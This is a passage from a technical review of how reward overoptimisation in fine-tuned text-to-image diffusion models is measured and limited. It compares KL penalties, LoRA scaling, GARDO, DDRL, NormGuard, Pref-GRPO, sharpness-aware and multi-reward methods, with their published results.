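| Measure | Policy gradient | DRaFT |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | About 1,000 | About 4,000 |
| Hours | 12.1 | 8.4 |
| Images generated | About 2.0 million | About 1.5 million |
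| Images scored | About 2.0 million | About 4.6 million |

The last row assumes that DRaFT scored three versions of each image, as its LV variant normally does. DRaFT gained reward faster per hour and per image generated, while the policy gradient method gained it faster per step and per image scored. People therefore preferred the images from the more sample-efficient method.

ReFL converged in the fewest hours, but its final reward was too high to compare it with the other two generators at equal reward. Its reward rose steadily during training, so it must have matched theirs at some earlier point. Human votes on a checkpoint from that point would have shown whether ReFL had a wider gap at the same reward or had trained for too long.

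## Experiments that hold the generator close to its starting point

To test the effect of drift, researchers can train the same generator on the same reward with and without a constraint that keeps it near the base model. This is a cleaner experiment than comparing two training methods, which differ in many ways at once. If the constrained generator has better held-out scores at the same proxy reward, drift is part of what causes the gap. If its held-out scores are the same at each reward and it only takes longer to get there, stopping the unconstrained run sooner would have worked just as well. VARD's penalty raised held-out scores at high rewards, which is one sign that drift matters.

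### The KL penalty for a chain of denoising steps

*Flow-DPPO* (2026) gives the usual objective for flow-matching generators, with the KL penalty summed over the denoising steps. In the notation used so far, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x_0,c) - \beta \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big].$$

Each term in the sum is easy to compute because both networks draw the next state from a Gaussian with the same standard deviation $s_t$. Only the means, $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, differ. For any next state $x$, the log of the ratio between its two probabilities is

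$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} = \frac{\|x-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2 - \|x-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2s_t^2}.$$

The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over states that the fine-tuned generator draws, which have the form $x = \mu_\theta + s_t\epsilon$. The two $\|s_t\epsilon\|^2$ terms cancel, the cross term averages to zero, and what remains is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{2s_t^2}.$$

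The sum of the KL divergences at each denoising step is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' distributions of finished images, as *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes.

Small changes add up quickly in this sum. Stable Diffusion 1.4 works on a compressed image of 16,384 numbers. If fine-tuning shifts the mean of each number by 1% of $s_t$, the KL for that step is $16{,}384 \times 0.01^2 / 2 \approx 0.82$, and the total over 50 such steps is about 41.

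The penalty is also much stricter at some steps than at others. With the noise settings that Liu and colleagues chose for Flow-GRPO, their formula for one step simplifies to about

$$1.58\,\Delta t\,\frac{1-t}{t}\,\|v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2,$$

where $v$ is the direction the network predicts, $\Delta t$ is the size of the step, and $t$ runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a clean image. For steps of the same size, a given difference between the two networks costs 81 times as much at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$. The penalty therefore holds fine detail more tightly than composition.

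The penalty is zero at the start of training. Its pull towards the base model's prediction then grows in proportion to the difference between the two models' predictions, until a further gain in reward no longer outweighs the added penalty. The formula doesn't depend on what people like, so the penalty can narrow the gap between reward scores and human preferences only if exploiting the reward model's errors moves the model further from the base model than real improvements do. The theory of a KL budget gives some reason to expect this, since reward models are least reliable far from the images that raters saw. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that the same value of $\beta$ gives widely different results with different architectures, which makes the penalty's strength hard to choose in practice.

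### Three ways to limit DRaFT

In 2023, Clark and colleagues compared three ways of limiting drift. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV and used PickScore as the held-out score.

- Early stopping. They scored checkpoints from different points in the run instead of only the last one.
- A KL penalty. They penalised the squared difference between the noise predictions of the fine-tuned model and the base model, but only at the last denoising step. Each penalty strength needed its own training run.
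- LoRA scaling. They finished training and then shrank the change to the weights.

LoRA scaling is possible because the fine-tuned weights remain separate from the original ones. A layer with original weights $W_0$ and trained matrices $B$ and $A$ computes

$$h = W_0x + \alpha BAx.$$

The factor $\alpha$ scales the change that fine-tuning makes to every adapted weight. Training uses $\alpha = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ afterwards halves the change, and $\alpha = 0$ restores the base model. As $\alpha$ increases from 0 to 1, the images change smoothly from the base model's style to the fine-tuned model's, so a developer can adjust the strength of fine-tuning without training again.

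Clark and colleagues found LoRA scaling more effective than either alternative at keeping PickScore high as HPSv2 rose. Distance from the base model alone can't explain this result, since an early checkpoint is also close to the base model. A scaled-down final generator contains a weaker version of everything it learned in 10,000 steps, including later learning that an early checkpoint lacks. Some of that later learning may have been useful in small amounts.

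The comparison is less fair to the KL penalty than it may look. The penalty covered only the last denoising step, so it constrained the earlier steps, which set an image's content, only through the weights they share with that step. All the runs also used weight decay, which mildly limits drift by shrinking the LoRA matrices a little at every update. PickScore is a weak check here because it shares HPSv2's CLIP network.

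### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

*PRDP* (2024) reported an early success with the full KL penalty. After 250 epochs of training on the LAION aesthetic score with 45 animal names as prompts, DDPO without a penalty generated similar images for every prompt, while PRDP, which includes the penalty, still generated the right animals. But PRDP also uses a different training objective from DDPO, so the penalty may not fully explain the difference.

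In 2025, Liu and colleagues isolated the penalty's effect by training SD3.5-M with Flow-GRPO on each of three rewards, both with and without the penalty. They set $\beta$ to 0.04 for GenEval and for text rendering, which measures how accurately an image reproduces requested lettering, and to 0.01 for PickScore. The last four columns of the table show scores on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts excluded from training.

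| Training reward | KL penalty | Proxy reward | DeQA (image quality) | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
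| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

In the GenEval runs, the generators trained with and without the penalty both score 0.95, so they can be compared at equal reward. Training without the penalty lowers every held-out score well below the base model's, while training with it lowers only DeQA, and only slightly. A generator can evidently learn to draw the right objects without the larger losses, so those losses came from drift that the task didn't require.

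Liu and colleagues suggest that the penalty barely changed the single-image scores under PickScore because PickScore overlaps with the measures they used to check it. The penalty visibly preserved variety, however. Without it, the generator settled on one style, and different starting noises gave nearly identical pictures.

### GARDO's selective penalty

*GARDO*, from December 2025, notes that a KL penalty holds back good changes along with bad ones. If the reward model correctly scores one image above another, there is no reason to stop the generator from making the better image more often. GARDO therefore penalises only images whose reward looks doubtful.

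GARDO estimates the uncertainty of each image's proxy reward by comparing it with two other scores, the LAION aesthetic score and ImageReward. For each of the three, it calculates the share of the batch that the image scores higher than. The uncertainty is the share for the proxy minus the average share for the other two. An image that scores higher than 95% of the batch on the proxy, but only 30% on the aesthetic score and 20% on ImageReward, has an uncertainty of $0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$. GARDO applies the KL penalty to roughly the most uncertain 10% of images, and raises or lowers that percentage when uncertainty leaves its recent range.

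GARDO also changes the reference model toward which the penalty pulls the generator. It replaces this model with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL term passes a threshold, and at least every 100 updates. In a run of 2,000 updates, the reference changes about 20 times or more. The penalty therefore limits how quickly the generator moves, but not how far it can end up from the base model.

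The last part of the method rewards variety. DINOv3, a general image-recognition network, turns each image in a group into a vector, and GARDO measures the distance from each vector to its nearest neighbour. GARDO then multiplies the credit of each image that scored above the group's average by its distance. Two images that each have a credit of 1.5, with distances of 0.1 and 0.4, end up with 0.15 and 0.6. Images that scored below average keep their negative credit unchanged, so the generator can't gain by making strange, bad pictures.

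The table gives results for SD3.5-M. Both GRPO runs omit the usual division by the standard deviation of the group's scores. That division can exaggerate meaningless differences when all the images score nearly the same.

| Training reward | Method | Updates | Proxy reward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | | | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text rendering | GRPO, no penalty | 600 | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
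| Text rendering | GRPO, KL penalty | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text rendering | GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval | GRPO, no penalty | 2,000 | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval | GRPO, KL penalty | 2,000 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same proxy reward as GRPO without a penalty in the same number of updates, and its held-out scores were much better. This supports its claim to limit reward hacking without losing sample efficiency. Its PickScore and HPSv3 on the GenEval task are still slightly below the base model's, so it mostly avoided damage and didn't make the images more attractive. (The aesthetic score and ImageReward also held up, but they aren't independent checks, because GARDO uses both to choose which images to penalise.)

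The ordinary KL penalty gave the best PickScore and HPSv3 on both tasks, but at a lower proxy reward. More training might have closed that gap. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary penalty reached 0.95 on GenEval with a PickScore 0.03 above the base model's, while GARDO's PickScore was 0.06 below the base model's. GARDO's main advantage over an ordinary penalty may therefore be speed.

Part of GARDO's improvement also comes from its variety bonus rather than from limiting drift. Without the bonus, its HPSv3 score on the GenEval task was 8.61 and its diversity 19.98, so the bonus accounts for over a quarter of its HPSv3 advantage over unpenalised GRPO and more than half of its diversity advantage.

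GenEval and text rendering measure correctness, but in a further experiment GARDO trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, a learned preference score. It raised the reward faster than Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty and scored higher than both Flow-GRPO and the base model on rewards not used in training. GRPO also improved the images, but it tended to add detail that the prompt didn't call for.

### DDRL's anchor in real images

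Flow-GRPO's penalty compares the fine-tuned network with the base model only on noisy images that the fine-tuned generator produces. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (2025) argues that this makes the penalty least reliable where developers need it most. The base model learned to remove noise from images like its training data, so its predictions are a poor guide once fine-tuning has taken the generator far from such images. The two networks can then agree closely even when the picture is bad.

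In a video generation experiment with a much larger KL weight, the measured divergence stayed stable throughout training, but later checkpoints still produced unrealistic noise textures.

Images can drift from the base model's even when the reported KL is small, probably because training code often averages the squared differences over all the numbers in the compressed image instead of adding them. A small enough KL over the whole chain does guarantee that the finished images are distributed almost like the base model's, but the averaged figure can be far smaller than the actual KL. SD3.5-M has 65,536 such numbers for a 512-pixel image, so an average of 0.0001 per number is a KL of 6.6 per step, or 66 over ten steps, which is large enough to allow considerable drift.

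The NVIDIA method, DDRL, reverses the direction of the KL divergence and measures it on data:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right].$$

The forward KL is averaged over the data instead of the generator's samples. Suppose half of the data are photographs and half are paintings, and fine-tuning leaves a generator that makes only photographs. The usual, reverse KL is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, but the forward KL is infinite because the generator gives no probability to the paintings. Forward KL therefore guards strongly against lost variety.

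The forward KL penalizes new kinds of image less than the reverse KL does. If 10% of a generator's output is noise textures that never occur in the data, the forward KL is $-\log 0.9$, about 0.11, while the reverse KL is infinite. So DDRL's advantage against noise textures can't come from the choice of divergence alone. It probably comes from measuring the forward KL reliably, on images the network has been trained well on, and from the way learning to denoise those images also changes the weights used for all other images.

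In practice, minimising the forward KL amounts to ordinary diffusion training. DDRL adds noise to images from a fixed collection, trains the network to remove it, and combines this loss with the reward objective. The collection can hold real images or images the base model generated beforehand, so the method needn't keep a copy of the base model in memory. At the optimum, the fine-tuned model samples from the data distribution reweighted towards high rewards. This gives a theoretical reason for the older practice, used in ReFL, of also training on captioned images.

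The study used more than a million GPU hours, mostly to fine-tune the video generator Cosmos2.5 in versions with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. The researchers also trained SD3.5-M on text rendering and collected thousands of double-blind human votes (10,000, according to a survey by Liu and colleagues). DDRL raised the rewards, and people preferred its output to that of the competing methods.

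These votes are the best human evidence that keeping a generator close to its starting point reduces the gap, since most studies of drift rely on other reward models. It is unclear from them how much of the benefit comes from staying close. If the fixed collection contains good real images, the generator also learns directly from those images, which the competing methods don't allow. A run that used only images from the base model would separate the two effects. The image experiment also used lettering as its reward, so it shows that DDRL prevents side effects from a narrow task but is weaker evidence about errors in a learned preference score.

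### Limits on one kind of drift

Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGuard*, asked whether all drift is equally harmful. A flow-matching network predicts a direction and a speed at each step. After fine-tuning SD3.5-M on PickScore with three methods, including DiffusionNFT, they found that the predicted speeds were 5% to 15% higher than the base model's at every step.

Longer predictions have a visible effect. Let $\epsilon$ be the starting noise and $x_0$ the finished compressed image. If every prediction grows by a fraction $\delta$ and keeps its direction, the image becomes

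$$x_0' = (1+\delta)\,x_0 - \delta\,\epsilon.$$

The noise and the image are almost uncorrelated, so the mean square of the image's values grows by about $2\delta$. A 10% increase in length therefore raises it by roughly 20%, which appears as strong contrast, sharp edges and unnatural colours. In two settings, the variation in brightness within an image rose by 24% and 46%.

Shortening the predictions after training didn't help, because the rest of the network had adapted to them. NormGuard instead adds a penalty during training, of the form

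$$\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\|v_\theta\|^2 - \|v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{\|v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}\right).$$

NormGuard lets the generator change the direction of its predictions freely and penalizes it only for making them longer. Across seven combinations of generator, training method and reward, the proxy reward hardly changed, and both GPT-4.1 and another vision-language model preferred NormGuard's images in all seven. For SD3.5-M trained on PickScore with DiffusionNFT, GPT-4.1 chose NormGuard 67% of the time and the ordinary version 30%.

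This suggests that the kind of drift matters as well as the amount. It also fits earlier studies' complaints that HPSv2 leads to oversaturated, over-sharpened images. But the two judges were told to look for flaws in colour, texture and edges, the flaws that NormGuard corrects. A person choosing a favourite might not mind the stronger contrast.

*GRPO-Guard* limits the size of individual updates. Like DDPO, GRPO methods clip the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each sampled step. For a Gaussian step, however, the average log of this ratio is

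$$-\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\mathrm{old}}\|^2}{2s_t^2},$$

which is the KL formula with a minus sign. The ratios therefore tend to fall below 1 and rarely reach the upper limit. In Flow-GRPO, the limit never took effect for updates that made a good image more likely. GRPO-Guard adds the missing term back, rescales the ratios so that one limit suits every step, and evens out the size of the gradients across steps.

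GRPO-Guard raised the gold score in all five comparisons at nearly equal proxy rewards. With SD3.5-M, the gold score rose from 0.88 to 0.99 for text rendering, from 0.84 to 0.89 for GenEval and from 1.16 to 1.20 for PickScore. Human evaluators who compared 100 pairs of images for each of the two correctness tasks also preferred GRPO-Guard for image quality. However, the SD3.5-M runs with GRPO-Guard used a third of the ordinary runs' learning rate, so smaller updates may explain some of the benefit.

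*GRPO-Guard* also tested the step weighting from TempFlow-GRPO, which was designed to speed up learning. The weighting raised the proxy reward much faster, but the gold score also began to fall much earlier. The curves are plotted against training steps, so they don't compare gold scores at equal proxy reward.

### Whether limits only slow training

A sceptic could say that every limit on drift amounts to early stopping. The limit slows learning, so the generator has degraded less after a fixed number of updates, but it would degrade just as much with enough time. Gao and colleagues' KL penalty worked this way in language models.

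Some results for image generators support the objection. *GRPO-Guard*'s supplement shows that a KL penalty made Flow-GRPO learn text rendering much more slowly. *GARDO* also reports a run that trained SD3.5-M on GenEval with DiffusionNFT and continued for three times as long.

| Method | Updates | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
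| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 21.85 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 22.54 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 21.96 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
| GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 22.59 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

Between 400 and 1,200 updates, the penalised generator's reward rose while its PickScore and HPSv3 fell, as the objection predicts. By the end, its PickScore was almost as low as the unpenalised generator's. But its HPSv3 was 10.04, compared with 5.66, and a difference of 0.04 on GenEval seems too small to explain that gap. GARDO's results are even harder to explain by slow learning, because it reached the highest reward in the shortest time and had the best held-out scores. None of the methods preserved variety, and even GARDO lost a third of it.

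*dFlowGRPO* (2026) found that an ordinary KL penalty did not slow training. It applies GRPO to discrete flow models, which build an image from a fixed set of codes. The generator reached 0.93 on GenEval after 3,300 updates both with and without the penalty, along similar curves, and the penalty considerably improved most of the other rewards. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty slowed learning with Flow-GRPO, but the penalised runs eventually reached the same high reward with better images, so they also concluded that the penalty isn't equivalent to early stopping.

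These results may differ from those of Gao and colleagues because of the reward. GenEval and text rendering have a maximum score of 1, and many different generators can get close to it, so a penalty can select one that has stayed near the base model. A learned preference score usually has room to rise further, and each further gain may require more drift, so a penalty would be more likely to slow those gains.

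There is less evidence against the objection for learned preference scores. Flow-GRPO's penalty preserved variety when training on PickScore but barely changed the other scores, and in TDPO's experiments, resetting neurons worked better than a KL penalty. *iADD* (2026) compared methods at a fixed reward and at a fixed level of diversity, and found that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking but didn't match its own method, which has no such penalty.

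Pan and colleagues tested early stopping most directly. They trained FLUX.2-klein, a small recent generator, on PickScore and compared NormGuard with several checkpoints from the ordinary run. RealScore comes from a detector of AI-generated images and is higher for images that look like real photographs. A vision-language model rated quality out of 10.

| Generator | PickScore (rescaled) | RealScore | Quality rating |
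|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run, update 160 | 0.898 | 0.259 | 6.08 |
| Ordinary run, update 180 | 0.901 | 0.252 | 5.99 |
| Ordinary run, update 200 | 0.905 | 0.240 | 6.05 |
| NormGuard, update 200 | 0.910 | 0.274 | 6.16 |

NormGuard had a higher proxy reward than any of the three checkpoints and did better on both other measures, so stopping the ordinary run at one of these points would not have produced the same generator. The differences in quality rating are small. A checkpoint from well before update 160 might have looked even more realistic, but with a lower reward.

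Holding a generator close to its starting point can also keep it from learning new abilities. In another of *GARDO*'s experiments, SD3.5-M was trained to draw between one and nine objects and then tested on drawing ten, which the base model did correctly 1% of the time. After 2,000 updates, GRPO succeeded 28% of the time without a penalty, 27% with a weak one ($\beta = 0.01$), and 9% with one four times as strong. GARDO, whose reference model changes during training, succeeded 38% of the time.

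## Experiments that change the reward

A KL penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward but doesn't fix the flaw. Researchers can also leave the generator unconstrained and change the reward instead. If one specific change prevents the damage, it suggests where the reward was wrong. For example, D²-Align restored variety by correcting a bias in HPSv2.1, and ArtifactReward raised realism by penalising distortions that other scorers had failed to detect. Other researchers have looked for more general causes, starting with how GRPO methods use small differences between scores.

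### Tiny differences between scores

GRPO methods turn each image's score into an advantage, which sets how strongly training makes that image more or less likely. For a group of $G$ images made from the same prompt, with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of image $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose three images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.082, so the advantages are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Scores of 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 have a standard deviation of 0.00082 and give the same advantages. A difference of 0.001, which may be noise, therefore affects training as strongly as a difference of 0.1.

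Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an illusory advantage in *Pref-GRPO* and argue that it causes reward hacking. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 with Flow-GRPO, the score kept rising, but the images became badly oversaturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. Training on UnifiedReward made the images unnaturally dark, but this happened later. The difference in timing fits their explanation, because HPSv2's scores within a group are closer together than UnifiedReward's, but the two reward models also differ in other ways.

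Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with the results of direct comparisons. A vision-language model called UnifiedReward-Think looks at every pair of images in a group and picks the better one. Each image's reward is its win rate,

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j),$$

so an image that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or 0.71. The win rates then take the place of the scores in the advantage formula. With eight images per group, the comparisons raise the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

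This switch changes both the reward model and the way training uses its output. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues also trained a generator on win rates calculated from UnifiedReward's ordinary scores, where the image with the higher score wins each comparison. The table includes results on UniGenBench, their 600-prompt benchmark, where Gemini-2.5-Pro checks whether each image meets specific requirements.

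| Training reward | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores added together | 61.81 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

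Converting UnifiedReward's scores to win rates greatly reduced the dark style even though the reward model stayed the same, so part of the problem came from how GRPO used the scores. But on UniGenBench, the conversion accounts for only 0.70 points of Pref-GRPO's 5.84-point lead over training on UnifiedReward scores. The rest came from using a different model to make the comparisons.

The illusory advantage doesn't fully explain the improvement either. Scores of 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 become win rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, which the formula turns into −1.22, 0 and 1.22 again, so trivial differences still drive training. But the conversion discards how far one image leads another. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven tied images gets an advantage of 2.65 from raw scores, while the top image in a ranking without ties gets 1.53. The conversion may help because an image that exploits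 UnifiedReward unusually well no longer gets an unusually large update.

Dividing by the standard deviation also can't be the only cause of overoptimisation, because reward backpropagation overoptimises without it. In *GARDO*'s experiments, GRPO without the division still lowered the held-out scores when trained on GenEval.

No human evaluators compared the trained generators. Five annotators checked 400 of Gemini's judgements for UniGenBench, and their majority agreed with Gemini 83% of the time, which supports using the benchmark to measure whether images follow their prompts. The other three scores in the table were poor indicators of damage, since all three are higher for the generator trained on HPSv2 than for the base model, even though the trained generator's images are oversaturated.

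Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the comparisons at random during training. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92, so the method tolerates random mistakes. These tend to cancel out over many groups, but a consistent preference for dark images would not.

### Sharp peaks in the score

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a classifier's answer. A generator trained by reward backpropagation can learn to make similar alterations. In 2026, Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, proposed that a reward model is least reliable where its score is sharp, meaning that a small change to the image can lower it a lot. They measured sharpness as

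$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x) - \min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta)\Big],$$

the average drop from an image's score to the lowest score within a small distance $\rho$.

One experiment fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and tracked the reward's sharpness during training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so these held-out scores tended to be lower when the reward was sharper. This is weak evidence that sharpness lowers the scores, because anything that rises steadily during a run will correlate negatively with anything that falls.

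A better test is to remove the sharpness and see whether the images improve. Kim and Sim do this by training on the lowest score within a distance $\rho$ of each image instead of the image's own score. Suppose an image scores 5, and an invisible change would raise its score to 7, but only on a peak narrower than $\rho$. After the change, the lowest score nearby is still 5, so the change doesn't increase the reward used in training.

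Finding the lowest score exactly would take too long, so the method takes one step in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

$$\delta = -\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}.$$

It does the same with the generator's weights $\theta$, shifting them by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. The generator makes an image with the shifted weights, the program adds $\delta$ to that image, and the reward model scores the result. Training then applies the gradient of that score to the original weights. This favours images and weights whose scores stay high under small changes, and it doesn't require retraining the reward model.

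The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2's test prompts, with HPSv2 as the training reward.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV, flattened reward | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
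| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, flattened reward | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

Flattening raised the proxy reward and both held-out scores for all three methods, so it did more than slow training down. It improved AlignProp the most, but without flattening AlignProp had gained only 1.4 points of HPSv2.1, compared with 11.4 for ReFL. Flattening may have compensated for poor tuning in AlignProp, especially since Kim and Sim tuned the size of their perturbations but kept the other methods' original training schedules. ReFL had trained well without flattening, and flattening improved it much less.

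The benefit was even smaller with Stable Diffusion 3, a newer generator. ReFL lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37, and flattening brought it to 22.41. Over the same training, HPSv2.1 rose from 30.48 to 31.43, so almost none of the gain in proxy reward appeared in PickScore.

Most of this evidence comes from other reward models, but 17 people also compared generators trained with and without flattening. Across two generators and two training methods, they chose the version trained with flattening 57% to 65% of the time for visual quality and 57% to 68% for matching the prompt. Kim and Sim consider this human comparison too small for firm conclusions.

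Flattening can remove only errors that are confined to small groups of similar images. HPSv2 gives higher scores to saturated colours across a wide range of images, so even the lowest score among an oversaturated image's close neighbours is high.

### Several rewards at once

A broad error may be easier to correct with a second reward model that doesn't share it. In the Gaussian example from earlier, preference and error each have variance 1, so half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in preference. If training instead uses the average of $K$ reward models whose errors have covariance $\kappa$ with one another, the error variance falls to

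$$\kappa + \frac{1-\kappa}{K}.$$

With four models and unrelated errors, this is 0.25, and preference accounts for 80% of the gain. With $\kappa = 0.5$, preference accounts for 62%, and adding more models cannot raise its share above 67%. Adding rewards therefore helps most when the models make different mistakes. *Pref-GRPO* found that adding CLIP to HPSv2 reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, and Hong and colleagues got a similar result by combining HPSv2 with an object detector.

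Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that a sum of rewards has another flaw, because prompts differ in how high a good image can score. Once a prompt's images reach that ceiling, only errors in the reward models can raise their scores further. They blame the usual loss, $C - \sum_k w_k R_k$, for setting the same target $C$ for every prompt, but $C$ is a constant and has no effect on the gradient. The more basic problem is that this loss keeps pushing scores up after the images have reached their ceiling.

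Their method gives each prompt its own targets. Before training, SD3.5-Turbo generates 50 images per prompt, and four reward models score them: CLIP, HPS, the group's earlier HP, and ICT, the part of ICT-HP that checks whether an image shows what the prompt describes. The method keeps only the images on the Pareto frontier. An image is off the frontier if another image scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. For example, suppose three images have ICT and HP scores of (0.9, 0.6), (0.7, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.5). The third is dropped because both of the others beat it on both scores. The first two stay because each beats the other on one score.

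During training, optimal transport matches the scores of new images to points on the frontier so as to minimise the total squared distance. Reward backpropagation through the last two denoising steps then moves the scores towards those points. The points are combinations of scores that the generator has already reached on the same prompt, so training pushes it less towards extreme errors.

Every 100 steps, GPT-4o also compared new images with examples of the damage that each reward model typically causes. At step 200 it detected oversaturation and stripes, so the program dropped HPS and went back to the checkpoint from step 100. At step 600 it detected pixelated textures, so the program dropped CLIP and went back to step 500. After step 800, training continued with only ICT and HP and took its targets from the current generator's best images.

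Ten human annotators compared images for 300 prompts from DiffusionDB, judging both visual appeal and how well the images followed the prompt.

| Alternative | Share preferring the Pareto-guided generator |
|---|---|
| SD3.5-Turbo (base model) | 76.3% |
| Trained on HPS alone | 74.2% |
| Trained on HP alone | 61.3% |
| Trained on a weighted sum of all four rewards | 79.6% |

The published win rates are all multiples of 1/93, so each probably comes from 93 decisions. Chance could shift each rate by 8 to 10 points. Even so, the generator trained on HP alone came much closer to matching the Pareto-guided generator than the others did, which suggests that much of the method's advantage came from choosing a better reward. The weighted sum did no better than the base model against the Pareto-guided generator, so summing the rewards may have produced no improvement that people could see.

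Ba and colleagues chose ICT and HP as the strong rewards partly because they predicted preferences with about 88% accuracy on two datasets, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. One of those datasets was the group's own, in which images from detailed prompts always count as better. The two rewards are based on the same assumption, so the 88% partly reflects that overlap. The human votes on the trained generators are stronger evidence for HP.

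### Written rules in place of one score

*AutoRubric-T2I*, from May 2026, tests whether the problem comes from reducing everything people like to one number. In its example of reward hacking, the prompt is for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training with HPSv3 as the reward, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. Liu and colleagues also saw unrequested people when they trained with DiNa-LRM, a reward model trained on HPSv3's data. The bias may therefore come from the human votes in that data rather than from either network.

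AutoRubric-T2I replaces the single score with a weighted list of written rules. It learns the list from 256 pairs of images with human choices:

1. Gemini-3-Flash explains why people preferred one image in each pair, then turns the explanations into general rules.
2. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller vision-language model, checks every image against every rule. The image's score on a rule is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "yes".
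3. A logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the human choices. A penalty on the size of the weights sets many of them to zero, which removes the corresponding rules.
4. Gemini looks at pairs that the remaining rules rank wrongly and suggests new rules. The process runs for ten rounds and keeps up to 20 rules.

The reward is $\sum_j w_j p_j$, where $p_j$ is an image's score on rule $j$ and $w_j$ is the rule's weight. The researchers used it to train SD3.5-M with Flow-GRPO. The table gives results on two automated benchmarks of how well images follow their prompts. AutoRule, an older method for extracting rules, gives them all equal weight.

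| Training reward | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule, from HPSv3's data | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, from HPSv3's data | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

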